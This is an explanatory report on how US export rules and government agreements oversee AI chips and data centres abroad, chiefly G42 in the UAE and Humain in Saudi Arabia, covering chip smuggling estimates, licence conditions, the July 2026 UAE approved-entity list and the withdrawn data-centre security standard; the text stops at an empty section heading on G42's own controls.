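# How two governments check the secure use of AI data centres abroad: audits, third-party validation and inspection

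## Why one government oversees AI data centres in another country

Training and running large AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), working together in data centres. American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of these chips. The United States controls their export, but many still end up abroad. The usual term for the chips abroad and the data centres that run them is foreign-hosted compute. Each site matters to both the exporting government, whose export rules cover the chips, and the host government, on whose territory it stands.

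US export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country. An operator (the company or institution that runs the data centre and is responsible for its use) can therefore break American law without exporting anything. A 2026 legal advisory on Mondaq warns that even an operator that only houses a tenant's servers may be liable if restricted GPUs or sanctioned users are found at its site. The US government can also press operators to comply without going to court, by threatening to refuse future export licences. AI chips last three to five years, so operators will need licences for replacements. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) calls this threat the US government's strongest tool for securing compliance.

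The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls. Most of the public record on recipients concerns three institutions in the Gulf. G42 is an Emirati AI company, and Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* lists it among the approved recipients of American AI chips. Humain is a state-backed Saudi AI company formed in 2025. KAUST, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, is a Saudi research university whose Shaheen III supercomputer runs on GPUs that BIS licensed.

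### Why the chips go abroad

The Gulf states have energy and capital, which large data centres consume most. The first phase of Humain's reported deal allowed it 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, the administration was considering allowing G42 the equivalent of more than a million Nvidia H100s by 2027. The world's largest AI data centre at the time held around 200,000.

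The US government has its own reasons to allow this. Chips tie a country to American technology, and if American companies do not supply them, others will try. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) makes this competitive case at length, noting that Huawei's cloud business extended its AI model service to nine more countries in April 2026, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The consulting firm discloses its own interest in the matter. The Commerce Department approved it as the outside security consultant for KAUST's chips, and the firm proposes making such a role a permanent part of the export regime.

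As controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of America's most advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Much of the new data-centre capacity in these countries served customers in China, who could not lawfully buy the chips but could apparently rent time on them.

### Chips that disappear

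The oldest fear is diversion, in which controlled chips reach a place, owner or use that nobody authorised. Typically a company outside China buys servers in its own name and passes them on through brokers. In the largest case so far, the Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that was forwarding them to China. Prosecutors allege that the buyer had no capacity to store or use what it was ordering (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026), which a visit to its premises might have revealed.

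Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers moved a total of 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

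Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered that total to account for false or overstated reports and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one handles, then adjusted for chips that bypass those sellers. It gave each uncertain input a range and ran a simulation that drew repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible totals. The median was about 530,000 for the export side and about 700,000 for the Chinese side. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the export side.

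The figure depends on a few guesses. The most important is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, so it counts each chip in an allegation as roughly four. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80% for this share, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for about nine-tenths of the allegations, and courts have yet to test most of the claims. The agreement between the estimates from the two ends is reassuring, but Epoch AI concedes that averaging them narrows the interval and raises the median, so some of the apparent precision comes from the averaging.

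Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, overlap with this one but only weakly confirm it, because ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the Center's model. A later comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses trade data instead. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. This gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though trade statistics cannot identify the chips or the people who moved them.

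### Chips that stay where they are

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips in data centres outside China that Chinese customers use remotely. Remote access means using a data centre's computing power over a network without holding the chips. BIS had once advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 a Chinese-headquartered company has needed a licence to receive the chips anywhere in the world, but the same company could still rent them. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to close this gap.

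An intruder or a disloyal employee could also steal a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, even if no chips leave the data centre and no barred customer opens an account. Whoever copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy therefore propose that large data centres follow the National Security Agency's cybersecurity guidance for AI systems and meet a standard equivalent to the one for federal contractors that handle unclassified data.

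The last fear is that authorised customers will misuse the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists uses that worry the US government, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Even a modest number of chips can matter. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, runs on 44,000 AMD chips, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think tens of thousands of exported chips would be enough for weapons modelling or sophisticated intelligence analysis. The problem remains even if an American company owns the site, because US cloud companies have limited sight of what their customers compute.

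Some in Washington also worry that Gulf companies with enough chips will become rivals at the frontier of AI. Whether they do depends on how many chips the US government licenses, so inspections cannot resolve this worry.

### The four questions

Oversight of a foreign data centre has to answer four questions:

1. Are the chips there?
2. Who uses them?
3. For what?
4. Is the site secure?

The overseeing government needs to know where the chips are, who uses them, what they are used for and whether the data centre is secure, and answering one of these questions reveals little about the next. Every chip can be in its rack while a barred company rents the whole hall, and a customer whose ownership papers are in order can still run a weapons simulation. The question of use is the hardest because the evidence lies inside the customer's own computation, which the customer has legitimate reasons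 to keep private. Security affects the other answers, since an intruder who can alter the access logs can also falsify the record of who used the chips and what they did. All the answers can also become outdated, because servers can be moved the day after a count and a Chinese company can buy the customer in the middle of a contract.

### Who can see what

Evidence on these questions comes from four sources, of which the operator's own report is the broadest. The operator holds the inventory, contracts, access logs and security incident records all year round. It also has the most to lose if the report reveals problems. Even an honest operator may know little. If it only leases space and power, it can see its tenants' server cages and electricity bills, but perhaps nothing about their customers.

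In third-party validation, an assessor that is neither the operator nor a government checks the data centre. The assessor can read the logs, test whether the access controls work and compare the inventory with the hardware in the racks. This will catch carelessness and clumsy concealment, but it is less effective against a determined operator, because the assessor relies mostly on the operator's own systems and records. An assessment can also be very narrow by design. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), which covers chips for China, an independent laboratory tests samples before shipment to establish how powerful the chips are. These tests do not show where the chips go afterwards.

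Government officers have the legal power to question people, and lying to them has legal consequences. But there are few of them, and abroad they depend on the host government. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Commerce Department agents worked with Singapore law enforcement when they made on-site checks of Megaspeed and interviewed the businesswoman Alice Huang. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the authorities there, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). An inspection can show what is in a building on a given day, but it shows much less about someone who logs in from another continent.

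Technical measurement uses signals from the chips or the building, such as location checks, power readings and network traffic records. It can run continuously, and an operator cannot change the readings by persuasion, although someone may try to spoof them. It is most useful for answering the first question. Power draw shows that chips are busy but not who is using them. Governments have only begun to require such data. The Chip Security Act, which a committee of the US House of Representatives passed in 2026, would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported chips, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

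The sources are most useful when compared. According to a press account quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Neither number looks suspicious alone. Even together they do not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 were diverted.

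### Measuring computing power

US rules measure computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which applies to any make of chip. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster with short, less precise numbers than with long ones, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels that advantage.

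Nvidia rates the H100, in its most powerful version, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros. So:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits the H100 performs about half as many operations, but its TPP is almost the same. The January 2026 rule applies to chips below 21,000 TPP, which includes the H100's successor, the H200. The November 2026 rule adds up the TPP that a data centre provides to companies from China and other listed countries, and sets a threshold of 12 million. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch.

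TPP measures a chip's maximum performance, so it is the same whether the chip is idle or busy. It also doesn't account for memory, which limits many AI tasks, so the January rule caps memory bandwidth separately.

### The rules since 2022

BIS has rewritten the controls repeatedly. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) dates the first of the current series to 7 October 2022, and BIS presented the October 2023 rules as reinforcing that first set. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was the most ambitious attempt at a worldwide system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes its exceptions for allies and approved data centre companies, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes what replaced it.

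| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips for China | BIS |
| October 2023 | Tighter controls, reaching Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries | BIS |
| 2024 | Data Center Validated End-User programme for pre-approved sites | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide chip licensing and a control on model weights | Holland & Knight |
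| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Federal Register |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China | BIS |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for the UAE government and approved companies | Federal Register |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Holland & Knight |

For the eighteen months after May 2025, the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other arms-embargoed states. The UAE was in one of those groups until July 2026, and after its removal BIS still required licences for buyers there that it had not approved. Malaysia and Singapore faced no such requirement until November 2026. Because BIS can attach conditions to the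 licences it requires, this difference probably helps explain why the most elaborate oversight developed in the Gulf, even though much of the evidence of diversion came from Southeast Asia.

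## The agreements and licences that create the duty to be checked

American officials have no general right to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. They can count chips or read an access log there only if the host government lets them in and the operator cooperates. In the Gulf, the US government has sought that cooperation in four ways.

A political framework sets out what two governments intend to do together. In an assurance agreement, named companies make commitments that governments can rely on. A licence condition attaches a duty to a particular export of chips, so anyone who breaches it breaches US export law. An approved-entity listing lets exporters ship without a licence to recipients that BIS trusts and has publicly named.

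| Form | Whom it binds | Who may inspect | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political framework | The two governments | Nobody, unless a later agreement provides for it | Either government, by withholding cooperation |
| Assurance agreement | The companies that sign | Whoever the agreement names | The parties, and indirectly the US government through future licences |
| Licence condition | The exporter, and recipients who accept the condition | Whoever the condition names, and BIS officers with the host's consent | BIS, through penalties and refusal of further licences |
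| Approved-entity listing | Exporters who rely on the list, and the listed recipients | BIS officers with the host's consent | BIS, by ending the approval or penalising a barred use |

The weaker forms are backed by the threat to refuse future licences. G42 has been subject to all four forms since 2024, so its case best shows how a promise between governments comes to apply to an operator.

### The Microsoft deal

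In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the Emirati company's board. G42's ties to China were the main obstacle. Its promise to divest from Huawei cleared the way for the investment, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg story. Around the same time, G42 told US lawmakers it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies.

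An Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement accompanied the investment and was meant to assure the American and Emirati governments that the companies would handle the technology safely. The parties have not published the full text, so outsiders cannot tell what G42 must report, who may enter its sites or what happens after a breach.

Microsoft was well placed to watch G42. Its director on G42's board could see internal papers that no inspector would, and as a supplier it could cut G42 off. But Microsoft had also invested in G42, so it might have preferred to fix a problem quietly. If a breach became public, G42 could lose its access to chips, and Microsoft's investment could lose value.

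The Emirati government is not a fully independent check either. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a member of the royal family. If G42 broke its word, the government would have to act against a company led by one of its own senior officials. G42's promises to US lawmakers had even less legal force. Members of Congress can hold hearings and write legislation, but they cannot fine a foreign company for breaking a promise to them. All of these commitments carried weight in 2024 because G42 needed BIS licences for advanced chips.

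### The May 2025 framework

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments agreed to deepen their cooperation in technology and to launch a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) cites a Commerce Department document of 15 May 2025, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The UAE also pledged in 2025 to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States.

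BIS still had to approve each chip recipient, and the framework alone gave it no right to enter a building. BIS first allowed American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in Emirati projects. Smith said in early November 2025 that Microsoft had been required to meet "very strict conditions". Those approvals did not cover Emirati companies, and G42 had to wait until later that month for its own.

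The approval G42 then received covered computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, a small part of what was planned. Even if each processor needs as much as 4 kilowatts, including cooling, the total is 140 megawatts, or about a seventh of the first data centre's capacity. BIS has licensed much less than the framework envisages, which gives the US government leverage because G42 has to apply for further approvals.

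### The licences for G42 and Humain

The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced generation of chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved equal amounts for Humain and G42, and made both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". These approvals turned political promises into legal duties for the two operators. BIS normally issues a licence to an exporter, such as a chip company or a server maker, and the recipient takes on its own duties by accepting the conditions. A failure to report can then put both the exporter and the recipient in breach.

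The Saudi approval also rested on a bilateral deal negotiated over months, and came in the week that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. People familiar with the American deals with both countries told Bloomberg that the deals include terms to prevent the diversion of technology to foreign adversaries, but would not describe the security conditions on the chip approvals. Humain has also publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. BIS can act on a breach of that promise only if it wrote the promise into the licence, and the licence conditions are not public.

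The terms for chip sales to the two Gulf partners need not be secret, since BIS has published conditions for chips that go to China. Under its January 2026 rule, set out in the Federal Register, an exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. The final recipient must also check its customers rigorously enough to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Individual licences may contain further conditions, but outsiders can still learn more about the terms for sales to China, a rival, than about those for sales to the Gulf partners.

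The public record shows that G42 and Humain have duties and that BIS can enforce them, but not how often the companies report, which events they must disclose or whether American officers may visit at short notice. An assessor with access to the conditions can check whether an operator meets them, while a legislator or journalist can only ask the Commerce Department whether it is satisfied with the operator's compliance.

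### How the July 2026 rule works

Eight months later, BIS replaced individual licences with standing permission for a short list of recipients in the UAE. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which licence exceptions exporters can use. It removed the UAE from two restrictive groups, one concerned with chemical and biological weapons and the other with missile technology, and added it to A:5, a group that receives favourable treatment.

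Leaving the missile-technology group would have opened chip exports to almost any buyer in the UAE, so BIS kept a licence requirement for the country and exempted only the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations. The Federal Register text has three categories:

| Recipients | Advanced chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
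| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization is a licence exception for other sensitive goods, including some military items. Exporters who use it must meet conditions on certification, notification and record-keeping. BIS extended it to the American companies partly so they could equip data centres with items such as thermal imaging cameras. Core42, which has its own entry, is G42's cloud and AI infrastructure business.

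The first category excludes state-owned corporations, government contractors and government grantees, so an Emirati company cannot claim approval just because the state owns it or pays for its work.

An exporter can skip the licence only if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) and every end user are on the list with approval for that kind of item. Purchasers and intermediaries need not be listed, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A*. This makes ordinary trade easier, since several companies may handle a server before it reaches its owner, but the list does not let BIS check in advance the brokers on whom smugglers rely. The exporter has to find out who these brokers are and whether the stated recipient will get the chips.

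The list also names companies but not their data centres. BIS marked the address column for G42 and Core42 "reserved", and the rule does not confine their chips to a particular building. An inspector tracing a shipment has to get the address from the exporter or the operator.

#### Who decides on new names

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, a written answer on how the export rules apply to it. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Secretary also decides whether the company may receive chips without a licence, use Strategic Trade Authorization, or both. BIS has five more days to notify the applicant and, if the company is approved, to start adding its name to the list.

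BIS assesses each request against US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". A past audit could matter most at this stage, but BIS does not require applicants to submit one, and it does not provide for a site visit before approval. Thirty days is a short time to inspect a large data centre and trace the ownership of its customers, unless most of the evidence already exists. The rule sets no default outcome for requests still undecided after thirty days, and it gives the Defense Department no formal role in the decision.

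The Emirati company MGX is not on the list, but BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve it. Morgan Lewis stresses that this promise authorises nothing by itself, so the exporter still needs a licence. BIS can therefore attach reporting conditions to chips for MGX that it did not attach to G42's listing, and MGX may end up with a stricter duty to report than G42.

#### The deadline for G42 and Core42

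The approval for the two Emirati companies expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect on 10 July 2026, unless BIS issues a further notice. Law firms have reported this date inconsistently. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the same date as the official text. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives 10 April, probably because Skadden counted from publication on 14 July. Morgan Lewis wrongly writes that the approval expires 270 days after 6 April 2027, which would be 1 January 2028, but correctly adds in brackets that the 270 days run from when the rule took effect.

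In its introduction to the rule, BIS explains that the two companies will have to apply for approval like anyone else if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April. It does not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis notes. G42 might satisfy the condition by moving its headquarters, incorporating an American parent or selling control to American owners. These changes would have very different effects on oversight. A new American parent would be easier for American courts and investigators to reach, but the same people could remain in charge of the same data centres.

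The binding part of the rule does not mention this condition. It only sets the expiry date and provides for a possible notice from BIS. Even if G42 became an American company in time, it would be prudent to obtain that notice before relying on the approval for another shipment.

### What remains to audit without a licence

The BIS list does not require a recipient to hire an outside assessor, file regular reports or admit American inspectors. Such duties usually come from licence conditions, and a shipment that needs no licence has no such conditions. The rule does not mention the conditions that G42 accepted in 2025, so it is unclear from the text whether they still apply to chips that arrived under the earlier licence.

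Approval does not override Part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licences for certain dangerous uses and barred users whatever the destination. A listed company therefore cannot knowingly pass its chips to a barred Chinese buyer. People who help with a violation, or who deal in the chips while knowing of one, can also be liable, and "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. Skadden advises exporters to confirm that every recipient has the right approval and to continue their full checks on restricted parties, end use, sanctions and records.

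These duties differ from an audit, in which an auditor looks for problems on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects one. Part 744 prohibits certain conduct, and BIS can punish violators only after it learns of that conduct. Exporters also do most of their checks around the time of the sale, when the chips have not been installed and the operator's future customers may be unknown.

BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications, for all kinds of goods, by about 50 a year and to save applicants $950 in paperwork. Each of those applications would have let BIS ask questions and set conditions, but BIS did not estimate the value of losing that opportunity.

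The April 2027 deadline partly makes up for this in G42's case. BIS will consider the company's record if it has to reapply, so G42 has good reason to keep its controls running and to collect evidence that they work. Emirati companies built compliance programmes, including G42's Regulated Technology Environment, for their earlier licences, and Morgan Lewis expects these programmes to shape what the US government asks of others in the region. G42's incentive is still less dependable than a duty, because the company could choose what to have assessed and could stop without breaking any term of its listing.

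BIS gave the eight American companies open-ended approval with no deadline, possibly because US authorities can subpoena and penalise them at home. But the approval also covers their Emirati subsidiaries, and a parent company's good standing with US authorities is poor evidence about who can enter a server hall in Abu Dhabi.

### What changed after July

G42 and Core42 were still on the list, with the same expiry date, when CustomsMobile, a website that republishes customs and export regulations, last checked the text on 26 August 2026.

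The November 2026 rule then removed part of the list's legal basis by formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. The UAE's licence requirement for the most powerful chips had rested on that rule, so BIS needed a new requirement. BIS's own summary names only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a new licence requirement, but Holland & Knight add the UAE and report an exception for transactions that involve only certain pre-approved entities. The approved-entity arrangement therefore continues in substance. If BIS carried the July list over unchanged, G42 and Core42 still have until 6 April 2027.

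The November rule also restored some of the scrutiny that was lost with the licence. Its limits on remote access by Chinese companies are in Part 744, so being on the list does not exempt an operator from them. Suppliers must now obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The legal duty is the supplier's, but the operator has to provide the evidence, and one that refuses may find that nobody can safely sell to it.

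BIS set a more direct duty for the five other countries. American companies can receive chips there without a licence only if monthly reports are filed. These reports identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. BIS did not require a comparable report for the UAE list in July. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips to Abu Dhabi with less regular reporting than it now needs in Malaysia. This difference is hard to justify by the usefulness of the evidence, since a monthly record of quantities and recipients would help an inspector equally in both places.

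BIS has also warned that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a downgrade of the country's status in the export rules. Host governments therefore have their own reason to prevent evasion. The UAE, for example, could lose the favourable status that BIS granted it in July.

### Special deals or one public standard

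In March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a more uniform system, which would have had three tiers: up to 1,000 chips, up to 200,000, and anything larger. Buyers in the largest tier could have faced site inspections. By number of chips, the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain would each have fallen into the middle tier. The million or more H100 equivalents that the administration had considered allowing G42 would have fallen into the top tier.

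The department withdrew the draft, so its tiers never took effect. On 14 July, the day the UAE rule appeared in the Federal Register, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would focus on other rules. The November rule set common limits on remote access but no common scale of inspections for large foreign data centres.

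BIS has a reasonable case for treating the UAE differently from other countries in Country Group A:5. The UAE belongs to none of the four traditional international export control regimes, and Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes this as an awkward fit with its place in the group. BIS trusts the whole state for most A:5 countries, but in the UAE it chose to trust named recipients, which let it favour a military partner without opening the market to every company there. When it announced the rule, BIS cited that partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse.

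Negotiators can also address problems that would be hard to foresee in a general rule. For example, G42 needed to divest its holdings in China, a requirement that would be irrelevant to a company with no such holdings. A temporary approval lets the US government see how a recipient behaves before committing further. Some security measures should stay confidential, since a full description of a site's defences would help an intruder.

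Special deals are hard for outsiders to compare. If G42 reports monthly and Humain yearly, the difference might reflect a careful judgement about risk or how well each side negotiated. The companies cannot plan for rules they have not seen, and an assessor may have to learn a new set of conditions at each site. Oversight under special deals also depends on which officials in Washington are in charge. The July rule gave the Secretary of Commerce decisions on the list, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS's announcement of it.

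A public standard would also have problems. Buyers would have an incentive to stay just below any threshold, so a scale like the one in the March draft would have to add up purchases by affiliated companies. Uniform duties can be excessive for a small research cluster and too light for a huge site with doubtful customers. BIS would also need enough inspectors to enforce the top tier's requirements, and host countries would have to agree to receive them.

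Much of this disagreement disappears if governments decide the number of chips separately from the evidence required about them. The number the UAE or Saudi Arabia should have is a political judgement, and governments will probably keep bargaining over it. The facts an operator must record about each chip can stay the same whatever number they agree on. BIS has already published such a list of facts for five countries without revealing anything about any site's defences.

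The choice matters beyond the UAE because Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become the template for other partners in the Gulf and elsewhere. If BIS copied the rule unchanged for Saudi Arabia, new shipments to Humain would no longer need the licences through which the Commerce Department imposed its security and reporting requirements. To keep those requirements, BIS would have to write them into the list.

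## The security requirements a data centre is tested against

Much of the standard for auditing the Gulf data centres is in licence conditions that BIS has not published. The most detailed public alternative came from the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which BIS created in October 2024, rewrote in January 2025 and abolished in November 2026. G42 has also described its own controls, the Regulated Technology Environment, though much more briefly.

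### The programme as BIS first designed it

A validated end user is a buyer that BIS approves in advance, so exporters can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS already ran this programme for companies in China and India, most of them in the semiconductor industry. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, BIS (2024) opened it to data centres in countries where exports of advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. BIS expected ten applications.

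BIS would approve specific data centres as well as the company that ran them. An operator could move chips within a country only between its own approved sites, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. An inspector would therefore have known which building to visit, whereas the July 2026 list for the UAE leaves G42's addresses blank.

An applicant had to disclose:

- its current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it
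- its ties to governments, armed forces and companies on US restricted lists
- the physical and digital security at each site, and the rules for staff access
- the design of its network and the companies that serviced it
- its plans for logging, staff vetting and security incidents, and the computing power that each use required
- its plan for keeping Chinese equipment and suppliers out.

A committee with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments would review the application, and could require a site visit before approving it. The applicant had to agree to later visits by US officials. Its government also had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be safe in its country.

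After approval, the operator had to report to BIS every six months on its chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer did with it. These reports would have addressed three of the four questions about a foreign site: whether the chips are there, who uses them and for what. If anything important in the application changed, the operator had to tell BIS promptly.

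BIS also told these operators that the conditions on their chips would end if the chips stopped needing a licence, though it could still review the records of earlier shipments. It remains unclear whether the same applies to G42. A similar clause in G42's licences would probably have released the company from its 2025 conditions in July 2026.

The 2024 rule was more useful for gathering information than for setting a standard. BIS asked applicants to describe their security, then planned to write conditions for each applicant according to the risk, so two operators could have complied fully while guarding their chips very differently.

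### The common standard of January 2025

BIS (2025) revised the programme as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies from the United States and close allies could seek universal status, which covered sites in many countries, while national status covered a single country. BIS says an applicant for national status had to own its computing capacity and pass a review by several agencies. National status also required an arrangement between the applicant's government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the status if either government withdrew.

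BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* gave both groups a common set of requirements. In the summary below, "listed countries" means China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

| Area | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Show that no listed country could control or influence the company through its owners, parents or subsidiaries |
| Building | Have no windows in the server core; run guard patrols at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response; meet parts of a Defense Department construction standard |
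| Networks and data | Meet a federal cybersecurity standard, with a yearly outside assessment; log usage; detect and defeat tampering |
| Staff | Vet everyone with unescorted access; exclude people who had worked for a listed country's government, armed forces or intelligence services; run a programme against insider threats |
| Supply chain | End dependence on advanced chips and network equipment from listed countries; track each shipment; report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days |
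| Records | Report the chips at each site every February and August; keep records for five years; open records and buildings to BIS |

The cybersecurity standard draws on NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, selects controls from that catalogue for systems of different sensitivity. BIS chose FedRAMP's "High" selection, meant for systems whose failure could do severe damage, and added nine controls, including attempts by testers to break into the building. Only a FedRAMP-accredited assessor that had already certified a cloud service at the High level could attest to compliance.

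BIS set further requirements for the weights of the most advanced models. Operators had to keep these weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every interface with access to the weights. If an interface was fast enough for all the weights to leave within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed channel, such as one that returned answers to users' questions.

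The six-month test is easy to turn into a number. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, or a trillion bytes, and six months last about 15.7 million seconds:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,700,000 ≈ 64,000 bytes per second

That is about twenty pages of plain text a second. A popular chatbot would easily exceed it, so the access restriction would apply to most commercial services. An assessor would therefore need to examine how the channel works as well as its speed.

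Other requirements left more to judgement. An assessor can check for windows in a few minutes, but must judge whether an operator has "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", which BIS also required. Private guards could do little if the host government decided to seize the chips. BIS also asked for a plan to vet staff, but an operator can have a good plan without following it well.

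BIS applied the tests of ownership and foreign ties to the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries. Those tests might not have covered relationships like those described in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. G42 told its visitors that it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, but Bloomberg had reported that those investments went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by G42's chairman. Lunate would be a sister company of G42 rather than its parent or subsidiary.

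Khazna, which develops data centres for Microsoft in the UAE, raises a similar difficulty. As of 2021, G42 owned 60% of it and the Emirati telecoms company e& owned 40%. In 2024 e& agreed to work with Huawei on infrastructure that included data centres. An assessor who looked only at G42 and its subsidiaries would have had no clear reason to examine that agreement, even though e& partly owned Khazna.

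### What became of the standard

The list of approved companies that BIS published in October 2024 contained no data centres, only members of the older programme for China and India, which is natural because the programme for data centres opened that day. It is unclear whether BIS approved any data centre later, but G42 and Humain received their chips in November 2025 under individual licences, which they would not have needed if BIS had approved them under the programme.

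Operators also had little reason to pay for an assessment. BIS gave them until 15 January 2026 to meet the main requirements on buildings, cybersecurity and staff, but announced eight months before that deadline that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The standard therefore shows what officials thought would make a site secure, but provides little evidence about how well the requirements work.

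According to Holland & Knight, BIS also removed the Data Center Validated End-User programme when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The firm's list of the main changes includes new duties concerning customers but no replacement for the standards on buildings, staff and networks.

There is no longer a public statement of which controls a foreign AI data centre needs. BIS can still write the old requirements into a licence, and an operator can adopt them voluntarily. Assessors can also still use the NIST and FedRAMP controls, which exist independently of the export rules.

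### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

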